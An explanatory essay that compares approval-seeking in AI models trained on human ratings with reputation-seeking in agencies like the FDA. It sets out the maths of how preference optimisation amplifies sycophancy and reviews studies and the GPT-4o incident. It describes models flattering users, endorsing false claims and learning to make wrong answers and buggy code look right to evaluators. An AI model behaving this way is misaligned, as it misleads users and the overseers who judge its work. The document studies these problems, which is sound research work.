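# Approval-seeking in AI trained on human feedback, compared with reputation-seeking in government agencies

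## What is being compared?

Approval-seeking in an AI system is behaviour that raises an evaluator's opinion of a response, whether or not the response is better. Political scientists have studied a similar pattern in government agencies since about 2000. Officials in these agencies pay close attention to how legislators, clients and the press see them.

Two examples show the similarity. A drug regulator is reviewing a promising medicine. The evidence is decent, but officials ask for one more study because approving a drug that later harmed people would bring hearings and headlines, and a delay will probably bring neither. In the second example, someone shows a chatbot a business plan for a shop whose expected sales would not cover its rent. The chatbot calls the plan exciting and suggests a name for the shop. During its training, people rated similar answers highly.

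In both cases, an audience's judgement shapes conduct, and the audience may be looking at only part of the matter. "Audience" here means any group whose judgement affects the agency or the model, which for a model includes users, paid raters and automated graders. One difference is that officials know they have an audience. They also value their colleagues' respect and want to keep their jobs, whereas a chatbot has no career and nobody has shown that it has pride.

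### Reputation as Carpenter defines it

The account of agencies comes mainly from Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, especially his 2010 book on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States. The book defines reputation as "symbolic beliefs about an organization", covering its capacities, intentions, history and mission, which many audiences hold at once. *Missing Areas in the Bureaucratic Reputation Framework* (Maor, 2016) quotes this definition and reports that scholars do not dispute it, and *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2011) gives almost the same one. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), Carpenter said that a reputation is whatever an audience believes about a person or an organisation, and that the same organisation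 can look like a good cop to one audience and a bad cop to another.

On this definition, a reputation consists of what other people believe about an agency. The agency can influence those beliefs but does not control them, and they need not be accurate. Maor says that what audiences "see" in an agency is largely what they infer, assume or feel. Carpenter also stresses that an agency gains from persuading people it is unique, in that it offers something no other part of government does.

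Carpenter divides reputation into four dimensions. The performative dimension concerns whether the agency does its job well. The FDA's great success here was its decision not to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in countries that allowed it. *Reputation and bureaucratic politics* (Rimkutė, 2022) also includes vigour in this dimension, meaning whether the agency shows enough strength in pursuing its declared aims.

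An agency's technical reputation depends on whether it is seen to have the expertise and methods to get things right. When the European Food Safety Authority came under attack over the weedkiller glyphosate, its director defended the scientific process and said that representing voters' values was a job for politicians. Procedural reputation depends on whether the agency is seen to follow the rules that law and science lay down. The FDA's handling of the contraceptive Plan B counts against its procedural reputation because its then commissioner, Lester Crawford, overruled a decision to allow sales without a prescription, against both the data and the consensus inside the agency.

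The moral question is whether the agency protects the people it should protect and treats them with compassion. Rimkutė quotes one of Carpenter's phrasings, "Is it flexible with respect to human needs?", and Carpenter cites the FDA's record of flexibility on drugs for HIV and cancer. The moral question also includes independence, since an agency controlled by the industry it regulates has failed morally even if its science is sound.

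Rimkutė says that a strong reputation on all four dimensions at once is especially hard to achieve. This is because an agency's audiences value different things and often want incompatible ones. Suppose the FDA approves a cancer drug early on thin data. Patients may think the decision is compassionate, while a statistician thinks it is sloppy. Requiring an extra trial would satisfy the statistician but anger the patients. So agencies have to choose what to emphasise and to whom. Rimkutė reports that European Union agencies have talked mostly about their technical quality and performance, though they have broadened their emphasis over time. She also concedes that researchers still know little about which dimension an agency will favour, or when.

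### What moves the officials

A theory of this kind depends on people caring what others think, and Carpenter believes they do. He told Harvard Magazine, in *Prescription for Error?* (2008), that the main consequence of missing the deadlines Congress set for drug reviews is criticism from investors, financial analysts and patient groups, and that money matters less. "This wasn't Congress's intent," he said. "But reputation turns out to be a very big incentive for agencies." The same article describes reviewers who try to avoid outside criticism while competing for status within the agency.

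In *Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Henry Miller paraphrases the theory as saying that bureaucrats also seek the esteem of others, and that the FDA has benefited from employees devoted to its reputation for scientific competence. Miller, who spent about fifteen years at the FDA, adds from his own experience that careers matter too. Approving a harmful drug is highly visible and can be "a career killer" for the people involved, while keeping a good drug off the market is "usually a nonevent".

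Miller, a critic of both the book and the agency, thinks the deeper motive is self-interest, in the form of bigger budgets and wider responsibilities. But Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that the power-hungry FDA is a myth, and that officials usually want authority when they think they can use it for public health. It is hard to tell who is right from officials' conduct alone, because an official who wants esteem and one who wants a larger department would both dread a scandal.

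The last motive is the agency's freedom of action. Carpenter (2004), *Protection without Capture*, describes reputation as a political asset. An agency can use it to win public support, persuade politicians to delegate authority and discretion, protect itself from attack, and recruit and keep good staff. For example, observers of the 1962 drug law credit the FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide with much of the extra discretion that the law gave the agency.

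The article also turns the regulator's caution into mathematics. Each product has a true danger, μ, which is roughly the number of people it would harm in a given period. The regulator cannot observe μ directly. It observes the harm that turns up in trials, which by time t has reached

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where z(t) is random noise with mean zero and variance t, and σ sets how noisy the trials are. Dividing observed harm by time gives an estimate of μ, with a typical error of σ/√t. Four times as much evidence therefore halves the error. An extra month of study teaches the regulator a good deal early in the review and rather little later on.

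Approval is hard to reverse, and the more dangerous a product proves to be, the more approving it damages the agency's reputation for protecting the public. Carpenter's regulator therefore waits until the payoff of approval exceeds the expected damage to its reputation plus the value of waiting for more information. Carpenter assumes that the regulator is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares about the average outcome but not the spread around it. It delays because it can learn more before making a decision that is hard to reverse, not because it dislikes risk.

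This complicates the opening example. A delay that protects the agency's image may also protect patients, because a dangerous drug would hurt both. Image and public interest diverge when audiences notice one kind of error and overlook the other, which is Miller's complaint. Concern for reputation also does not always slow an agency down. Where patients are well organised, delay becomes politically damaging, and an approaching deadline draws the criticism that reviewers hope to avoid. Carpenter expects an agency to be strict under some conditions and helpful to drug developers under others, depending on who is watching.

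### How ratings shape a model

The other half of the comparison starts with a language model trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it is a poor assistant. It may follow a question with five more questions, as many documents do. Developers usually train it next on sample conversations so that it replies to questions. The same prompt can still produce a blunt answer on one attempt and a gushing one on the next, each with some probability. The base policy is this distribution of responses before any training on preferences.

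Preference training adjusts the model so that it produces more of the responses that raters or users prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a paid rater reads both and picks one. Once the developers have collected many such choices, they train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r. In the standard version, the gap between two of these numbers gives the predicted chance that a rater would pick response A over response B:

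P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to prefer either. If A leads by one point, there is about a 73% chance the rater prefers it, and if A leads by two points, about 88%. The rater may have liked A because it was correct, kind, or easy to read, or because it agreed with something the rater already believed, and the score combines all these reasons into one number.

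In the next stage, optimisation, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's internal weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. People never read most of these answers. Optimisation pressure is how strongly this process pushes towards high scores. Under enough of it, a model will settle on strange responses that score well but that no person would like, so developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the base policy. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the same human choices between pairs of responses.

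Suppose that raters who compare a warm answer with a candid one pick the warm answer six times in ten. By the formula above, the reward model learns to score the warm answer about 0.4 points higher, and optimisation then makes warm answers more common. This can happen even if nobody asks for flattery and the AI has no internal representation of raters.

Researchers use "sycophancy" for one form of approval-seeking, in which a model endorses or flatters a user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Praising a good plan or delivering bad news gently is not sycophancy. Approval-seeking also includes answers that sound surer than the evidence allows or are padded to look thorough, which may win high ratings without flattering anybody. Neither term implies that the model desires anything.

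Paid raters are only one source of judgements. Chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can use the clicks in training. Automated graders, often language models applying written criteria, can score far more answers than people could read. On public leaderboards, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Even if those votes are never used in training, a company can test several versions and release the one that ranks highest. In that case, the voters have selected among finished models, much as raters select among responses.

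### The question

Can selection by ratings produce reputation-like behaviour in an AI model, which has neither pride nor a career? Behaviour is "reputation-like" if a concern for reputation would explain it in a government agency, whether or not the model has anything resembling that concern.

The study of regulation gives a good reason to leave the question open. The economist George Stigler advised scholars to infer the purpose of a regulation from who gains by it. By that reasoning, if big drug companies get faster approvals, they have captured the regulator. Carpenter built a model with no capture in it and got the same pattern. In his model, the agency becomes familiar with a firm that submits many products, which reduces uncertainty and speeds approval, even when the firm's reputation for safety is below the industry average. A chatbot's flattery of its users also has more than one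 possible explanation. The system may somehow aim at approval, or training may simply have made agreeable sentences more likely.

Scholars have compared AI with human agents before, though apparently not using Carpenter's theory. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) is about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Kolt draws on the common law of agency and on the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which concerns what can go wrong when one party (the principal) hands work to another (the agent). Kolt finds familiar problems in AI agents, which may know things their users do not, have discretion, and may not be loyal. Kolt argues that the usual remedies of well-designed incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems whose decisions nobody can interpret and which operate at great speed and scale.

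In many economic models of reputation, a principal infers an agent's hidden "type", a fixed trait such as honesty or competence, from its actions. Carpenter instead describes an agency that answers to several audiences with conflicting demands, and Rimkutė also contrasts this with the principal-agent approach. The agency's reputation is made up of all these audiences' beliefs about it, and there is no single underlying type that they are all trying to discover.

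Carpenter wrote about governments and has not drawn the analogy to trained models. The analogy has four parts, and any one could be wrong even if the others are right.

The most basic point of comparison is the gap between how good something looks and how good it is. Carpenter acknowledges that the FDA's reputation for safety may not be "deserved", since drug companies might have improved their products anyway. For a model, the gap is between answers that raters approve of and answers that are true or useful. If raters could always tell the difference, training on their approval would be training on quality, and there would be little reason to compare models with agencies.

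An agency also has several audiences and presents itself differently to each. The FDA projects warmth towards patients and, according to a 2007 draft of Carpenter's *Reputation and Power*, a fiercer image towards drug companies and physicians. A model would do something similar if it gave opposite answers to users with opposite opinions, or if it behaved better in front of evaluators than in ordinary use. Adapting to the reader would not be enough, since a doctor and a child should get different explanations of the same disease.

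At first sight, the analogy looks weakest when it comes to time, because agencies accumulate reputations over many years. The FDA was still drawing on its reputation from thalidomide decades later, and an agency with such a record has something to lose by admitting a mistake. Many chatbot conversations begin with no memory of earlier ones, so the model's counterpart to protecting a reputation may have to be much smaller, such as defending an answer it gave a few lines earlier.

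Finally, a good reputation can protect an agency from control. "Power supports the agency's reputation, and reputation feeds the power," Carpenter writes. He does not regard this as sinister. He argues it is plausible that, in a democracy, a powerful agency ought to be one that people trust and think expert. But Rimkutė cites Anthony Bertelli and Madalina Busuioc, who warned in 2021 that an agency with a strong enough reputation can constrain the politicians who are supposed to direct it, and can hide its failures for a while. Users might similarly protect a popular model by objecting when its developer tried to correct or withdraw it, even if the model did not intend this.

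## How does training on ratings reward looking good?

Carpenter and Krause write that audiences see a government agency only dimly. A senator on an oversight committee forms a view of the agency from testimony, a newspaper story or a letter from an angry constituent, without watching its chemists read trial data. A rater comparing two chatbot answers is in a similar position, able to read both answers but often unable to see what makes one better. If the question is whether a clause in a lease is enforceable, a rater without legal training can tell which answer is clearer and more courteous, but may have to guess which is correct.

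People get more evidence about an agency's decisions as time passes. If an agency approves a dangerous drug, patients are eventually injured, and people may then think less of the agency. A rater chooses between two answers on the spot. If the answers are business plans for a shop, the choice goes into the training data long before anyone could learn that the shop had failed.

When the AI is an agent, evaluators may see even less of what it does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses deliberately simple cases in which an agent runs commands on a computer and the human evaluator sees only a log file. Training on the evaluator's choices can then produce "deceptive inflation", a policy whose results the evaluator systematically overestimates. It can also produce wasteful behaviour. For example, an agent can install a software library quietly, so that the log shows only errors, or it can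 turn on a setting that prints a long record. The evaluator would rather not see the long record of a successful installation, but training may favour printing it because the evaluator otherwise underestimates what the agent has done. Officials do much the same when they write a long memorandum mainly to show a committee that they were busy.

When raters cannot check an answer, training favours flattery only if their errors lean towards flattering answers. If they erred equally often in both directions, their errors would largely cancel.

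### From a comparison to a policy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when such a lean changes a model's behaviour. They study only cases where a user states or implies a false belief and the response either endorses or corrects it. They leave out errors the model would have made without any hint from the user. Most of their algebra, however, applies to any feature a response may have or lack, such as padding or a confident tone.

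They start from the usual formula for predicting raters' choices from reward scores, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. It also runs backwards. If raters choose response A over response B in a share p of comparisons, then a reward model that fits their choices perfectly must set the scores so that

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split gives a gap of zero. If A wins 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

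Then comes optimisation. With the usual penalty for drifting from the base policy, the training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base policy

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. When it is large, drifting away costs little and the scores dominate. For any given prompt, this problem has an exact solution:

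new probability of y = base probability of y × e^(β·r(y)) / Z

where y is a response, r(y) is its score, and Z is the average of e^(β·r) over the base policy's responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. So each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its score.

The effect on behaviour takes one more step. Let g equal 1 for a response that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it, so that the average of g is the share of responses that agree. Under the new policy that average is the base policy's average of g × e^(β·r), divided by Z. Subtracting the old share leaves

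new share − old share = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

Shapira and colleagues calculate the covariance over the base policy's responses. It is positive when agreeing responses tend to carry more weight than correcting ones. Optimisation therefore makes a behaviour more common exactly when the responses that show it tend to carry more weight than the others the model was already giving.

For a feature that is either present or absent, the formula becomes simpler. If the base policy agrees in a share a of its responses, the change is

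a(1 − a) × (average weight of agreeing responses − average weight of correcting responses) / Z

When a is 0 or 1 the change is zero, whatever the raters think.

### A worked example

Suppose a user falsely believes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. The base policy agrees with the user 40% of the time. Raters shown one agreeing and one correcting response pick the agreeing one in 60% of comparisons. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all agreeing responses have the same score and all correcting responses score zero.

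The reward gap is then 0.405. At β = 1, an agreeing response has weight e^0.405 = 1.5 and a correcting response has weight 1. Z is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2, so the share of agreement rises from 40% to 0.6/1.2, or 50%. The covariance formula gives the same increase of ten percentage points, 0.4 × 0.6 × (1.5 − 1) / 1.2 = 0.10.

Each further unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by another 1.5. The table shows the effect of increasing β, including when the raters lean the other way.

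| Optimisation pressure | Raters prefer agreement 60% of the time | 50% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (β = 0) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| β = 1 | 50% | 40% | 31% |
| β = 5 | 84% | 40% | 8% |
| β = 10 | 97% | 40% | 1% |

The raters in the first column of results have only a mild preference for agreement, choosing it 60% of the time and the correction 40%. Optimisation amplifies that preference because it moves the model towards whichever response scores higher. Under strong pressure, the model endorses the error 97% of the time. When raters prefer agreement less than half the time, the same process favours the correction, and the model almost stops endorsing the error.

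This is also why optimisation can amplify a bias in the ratings but cannot create one. In the 50% column the weights are equal, so the probabilities stay the same however large β becomes. The base policy must also give agreement some probability, though not much, since no weight can raise a probability of zero. Shapira and colleagues write that a base policy confident in its own knowledge effectively eliminates the amplification, which is right under mild optimisation pressure. But if the base policy in the example agreed only 1% of the time, the 60% lean would still raise that to 7% at β = 5 and to 37% at β = 10.

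In real models, much of the sycophancy may come from the base policy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three families of open models at successive stages of training and found that most of it was already present before preference training began.

Nothing in the calculation requires a model to represent its raters, so flattery by itself is poor evidence that it does.

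### When averages mislead

Scores vary among agreeing responses and among correcting ones. Tactful agreement, for example, scores differently from grovelling agreement. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure the raters' bias by averaging ln(p / (1 − p)) over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, where p is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreement and correction. Under weak optimisation, the sign of that gap determines whether agreement increases.

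Raters who usually prefer agreement need not produce a positive gap, as Shapira and colleagues prove with a construction. To put numbers on their construction, suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses are tactful and beat a correction 70% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that raters would choose it once in ten thousand comparisons. Agreement then wins 63% of all comparisons with a correction. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × (−9.21), or about −0.16, because a response must have a very low score to lose almost every time.

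In this case, very light optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer, but stronger optimisation would make it more common. By β = 1, the fawning responses have lost nearly all their probability, the tactful ones have become more likely, and agreement has risen from 40% to about 58%. Developers who looked at the average reward would have expected an improvement, but they would get a model that flatters more often and less obviously.

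Rare responses can also push the other way. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the remaining corrections are superb and score 3. Agreement has the higher average score, and at β = 0.5 its share of responses has risen from 40% to 45%. By β = 2, the exponential weighting favours the superb corrections so strongly that agreement has fallen to 11%. So we can't safely assume that a little more optimisation will continue the recent trend.

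People's choices may also be inconsistent in ways that no set of scores can reproduce, in which case the reward model learns the scores that fit best. Shapira and colleagues show that a bias in the choices still carries through to these scores if it exceeds a bound that grows with the fitting error. A weaker bias may not, and they give a four-response example in which raters favour agreement on average but the best-fitting scores favour correction.

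### What the reward models favoured

To measure how often actual reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from a public test set for sycophancy. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. The muscle-and-fat question is one they used.

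Researchers had a model write 128 responses to each prompt, 64 under an instruction to support the user's stance and never correct it, and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored every response with public reward models, which had been trained on human comparisons and ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar for small and large reward models.

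On the other 60 to 70% of prompts, the reward models scored corrections higher. Optimising against them should therefore make a language model more truthful on some questions and more sycophantic on others. The net effect depends on the proportion of each, the size of the reward gaps, and how evenly the base policy's probability is split between correction and sycophancy on those prompts.

A second experiment tested the predicted direction with best-of-N, a simpler kind of optimisation that works without retraining the model. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets only the top one. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching covariance result for this method, except that only the ranking of the responses counts. In the worked example, every agreeing response outscores every correcting one, so the user gets a correction only if all N answers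 are corrections. With N = 4, the chance of agreement is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, and it would be the same if the reward gap were a hundred times smaller.

The experimenters sorted the prompts by whether the measured gap favoured agreement or correction, then applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it on the full set of prompts.

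The sorting test supports the theory, but its success was partly built in because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers. The prediction could still have failed, since the answers came from another model that nobody had told to agree or to correct. No human raters took part, so the experiment tests the step from scores to behaviour, while the step from raters' choices to scores is supported only by the mathematics.

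Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the 30 to 40% figure. Responses written under instructions to support the user may also sound warmer or more assured than those written under instructions to correct them, and the experiment did not control for length or emotional tone. A reward model that scores assured responses higher would then appear to favour agreement. A few prompts are also odd tests of truthfulness, such as a question about the model's favourite colour that suggests blue.

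The theory assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and that training finds the exact optimum. Real training falls well short of this, and a real model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so training on one question can change its answer to another. Companies also often use reward models that are larger than the public ones and that outsiders cannot examine. The result is most useful for showing the direction in which training pushes a model, and it does not predict how sycophantic any particular chatbot will be.

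### Why raters might lean towards agreement

Raters may favor agreement partly out of politeness, preferring a reply that spares the user's feelings even when they know the user is wrong. Consistent with this, earlier work by Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views made raters more likely to prefer a response, even after controlling for truthfulness.

A rater may also share the user's mistake. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat will in good faith mark down an answer that corrects this belief. Shapira and colleagues reason that this should happen most when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater and the mistaken user are the same person. They conjecture that such data produces more sycophantic models than data from independent raters, but did not test this.

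Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable the preferred and rejected responses were in three large existing sets of human comparisons. On a sample, the model's grades matched the majority label of human judges about 92% of the time.

In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The rest were ties. In Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. Excluding ties, raters in both preferred the more agreeable response about 59% of the time, which is close to the preference in the worked example. In Community Alignment, which drew its raters from five countries to capture diverse values, the figure was only about 52%.

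Those totals overstate the problem because they include many cases in which the user was right. Agreement with a correct claim deserves a high rating, and raters in all three datasets favoured agreement with valid factual claims. For invalid claims about morality and personal relationships, raters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but favoured the less agreeable response by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

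The Chatbot Arena result roughly fits the conjecture about people rating their own prompts, because its voters judge answers to questions they asked. But the three datasets differ in their instructions, their prompts and the models that wrote the responses, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that a reward model could learn to favour agreement too broadly even when raters make no mistakes. If most users in a dataset are right about most things, and raters correctly reward the model for agreeing with them, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general and reward it even when users are wrong. The researchers did not train any models on the datasets, so how far reward models generalise in this way remains unknown. An agency's audience can make a similar mistake when years of sound decisions lead people to trust one that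 nobody has checked.

The criteria that people or other models write for automated graders can reward politeness, even though the graders have no feelings to protect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model, without mentioning sycophancy, to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

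For each of twenty such values, they then trained one copy of a small language model on criteria that emphasised the value and another on criteria that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test responses on average and the second in 36.9%. The gap grew with optimisation, from 0.3 points after ten steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, as the theory predicts for a fixed bias in the reward.

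It was still small, and the experimenters had picked the twenty values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. With twenty values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

Human raters also get tired and lose concentration. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to similar minimal greetings that offered help, and another who gave 91 to a response that only repeated the prompt. Careless ratings like these are close to random, and in the Bradley–Terry model random ratings pull every preference towards 50%. They weaken whatever the other ratings teach, including a preference for accuracy, but do not in themselves favour agreement.

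Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who rate under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If so, their errors would lean the same way, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove them. They illustrate this with made-up figures. If a fifth of ratings come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. In the worked example, a gap of that size would raise agreement from 40% to about 69% at β = 10.

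Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on whether this happens. They cite evidence of distress among annotators, but it comes mainly from content moderation, where workers look at violent and abusive material for hours, and it may not apply to people comparing chatbot answers. They propose a pilot study on public models, but it would only check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. Their most direct prediction is that the more disturbing material a rater has seen, the more the rater will prefer validation. Testing this would require records of individual raters over time, which AI companies and their contractors do not normally publish.

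## How much do trained models flatter and mislead, and does the training cause it?

Researchers have measured at least three behaviours that win approval at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A chatbot may agree with a false claim, such as that muscle turns into fat. It may flatter or validate the person, for example by telling someone who let a friend down that they were only looking after themselves. It may also make wrong work look right, for example by backing a mistaken answer with an invented statistic. The evidence that training on ratings causes these behaviours is better for the last one than for the other two.

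### Agreement with false claims

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants trained on human feedback: Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Llama 2 from Meta. In one task, the assistant commented on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem. Comments on the same text were warmer if users said they liked it or had written it, and harsher if they said they disliked it.

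In another task, the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer to a factual question. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. When the assistants analysed famous poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet, they often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked. In the last task, the user doubted a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

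All five assistants had been through the same general kind of training, so these tests could not show whether the training was responsible. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked at what the ratings rewarded. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression:

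P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Here φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much that feature affects the preference when the other features are equal. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the reward gap split into 23 parts. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

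Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features of a winning response, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped a response win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, enough to turn an even split into about 56 to 44. That is a weaker preference than the 60% in the worked example above, but strong optimisation could still turn it into a large change in behaviour.

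The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred explained corrections, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. The researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so an ordinary flattering answer would probably have done worse.

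Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the answer it scored highest, from up to 32, made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or misattribution. But biased feedback and repeated misattributions became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model was already sycophantic when that reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training probably contributed, but that a reward model strongly penalising sycophancy should have trained it out.

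### Wrong work that looks right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied evaluators who had no opinion for a model to flatter and earned more when they judged correctly. In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

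The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and once with one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated a hurried evaluator. Evaluators in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Real evaluators' verdicts correlated with this substitute almost as closely as with one another's (0.59 against 0.63).

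After training, evaluators approved of the models' work more often, but the models were barely more likely to be correct.

| Task and training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

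The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators judged wrong answers to the same questions each time. With the first reward, they did worse than chance after the model was trained. They had not become lazy, since they used the full three minutes on passages and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on programs from before training.

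The answers had changed in ways that made errors harder to spot. Before training, arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or cited something irrelevant. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more plausible. The programs became more tangled, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on a few tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The model's program from before training passed 58.3% on the same problem, and it was clearly laid out, with an error that was easy to find. Similarly, an agency that knows which figures a committee always requests can polish those and neglect the rest.

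To test whether the flawed rewards were to blame or any reinforcement learning would have had the same effect, Wen and colleagues also trained the models with an accurate reward, given only when an answer was correct or a program passed every test. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the flawed rewards.

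For programs, this is good evidence that the flawed reward was the cause, since the control differed mainly in having more tests. The evidence is weaker for questions because the accurate reward did not depend on the model's argument. Training therefore gave the model no incentive to argue well, and evaluators often found its explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure. Some of the difference may come from not rewarding persuasion at all. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

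### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and finished rolling out the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

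OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

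A modest change in the weights can make training start to favour flattery. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the main signal penalises a flattering response by 0.5 points and the thumbs ratings reward it by 0.8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs ratings 20%, flattery loses 0.24 points overall (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 lost, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 gained). If the split is 60% to 40%, flattery gains 0.02 points.

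Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, whose clicks, usage and side-by-side choices suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users had liked it, and later called that "the wrong call".

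So users' approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release. An agency would make the same mistake if it surveyed the companies it regulates to check whether it was too lenient with them.

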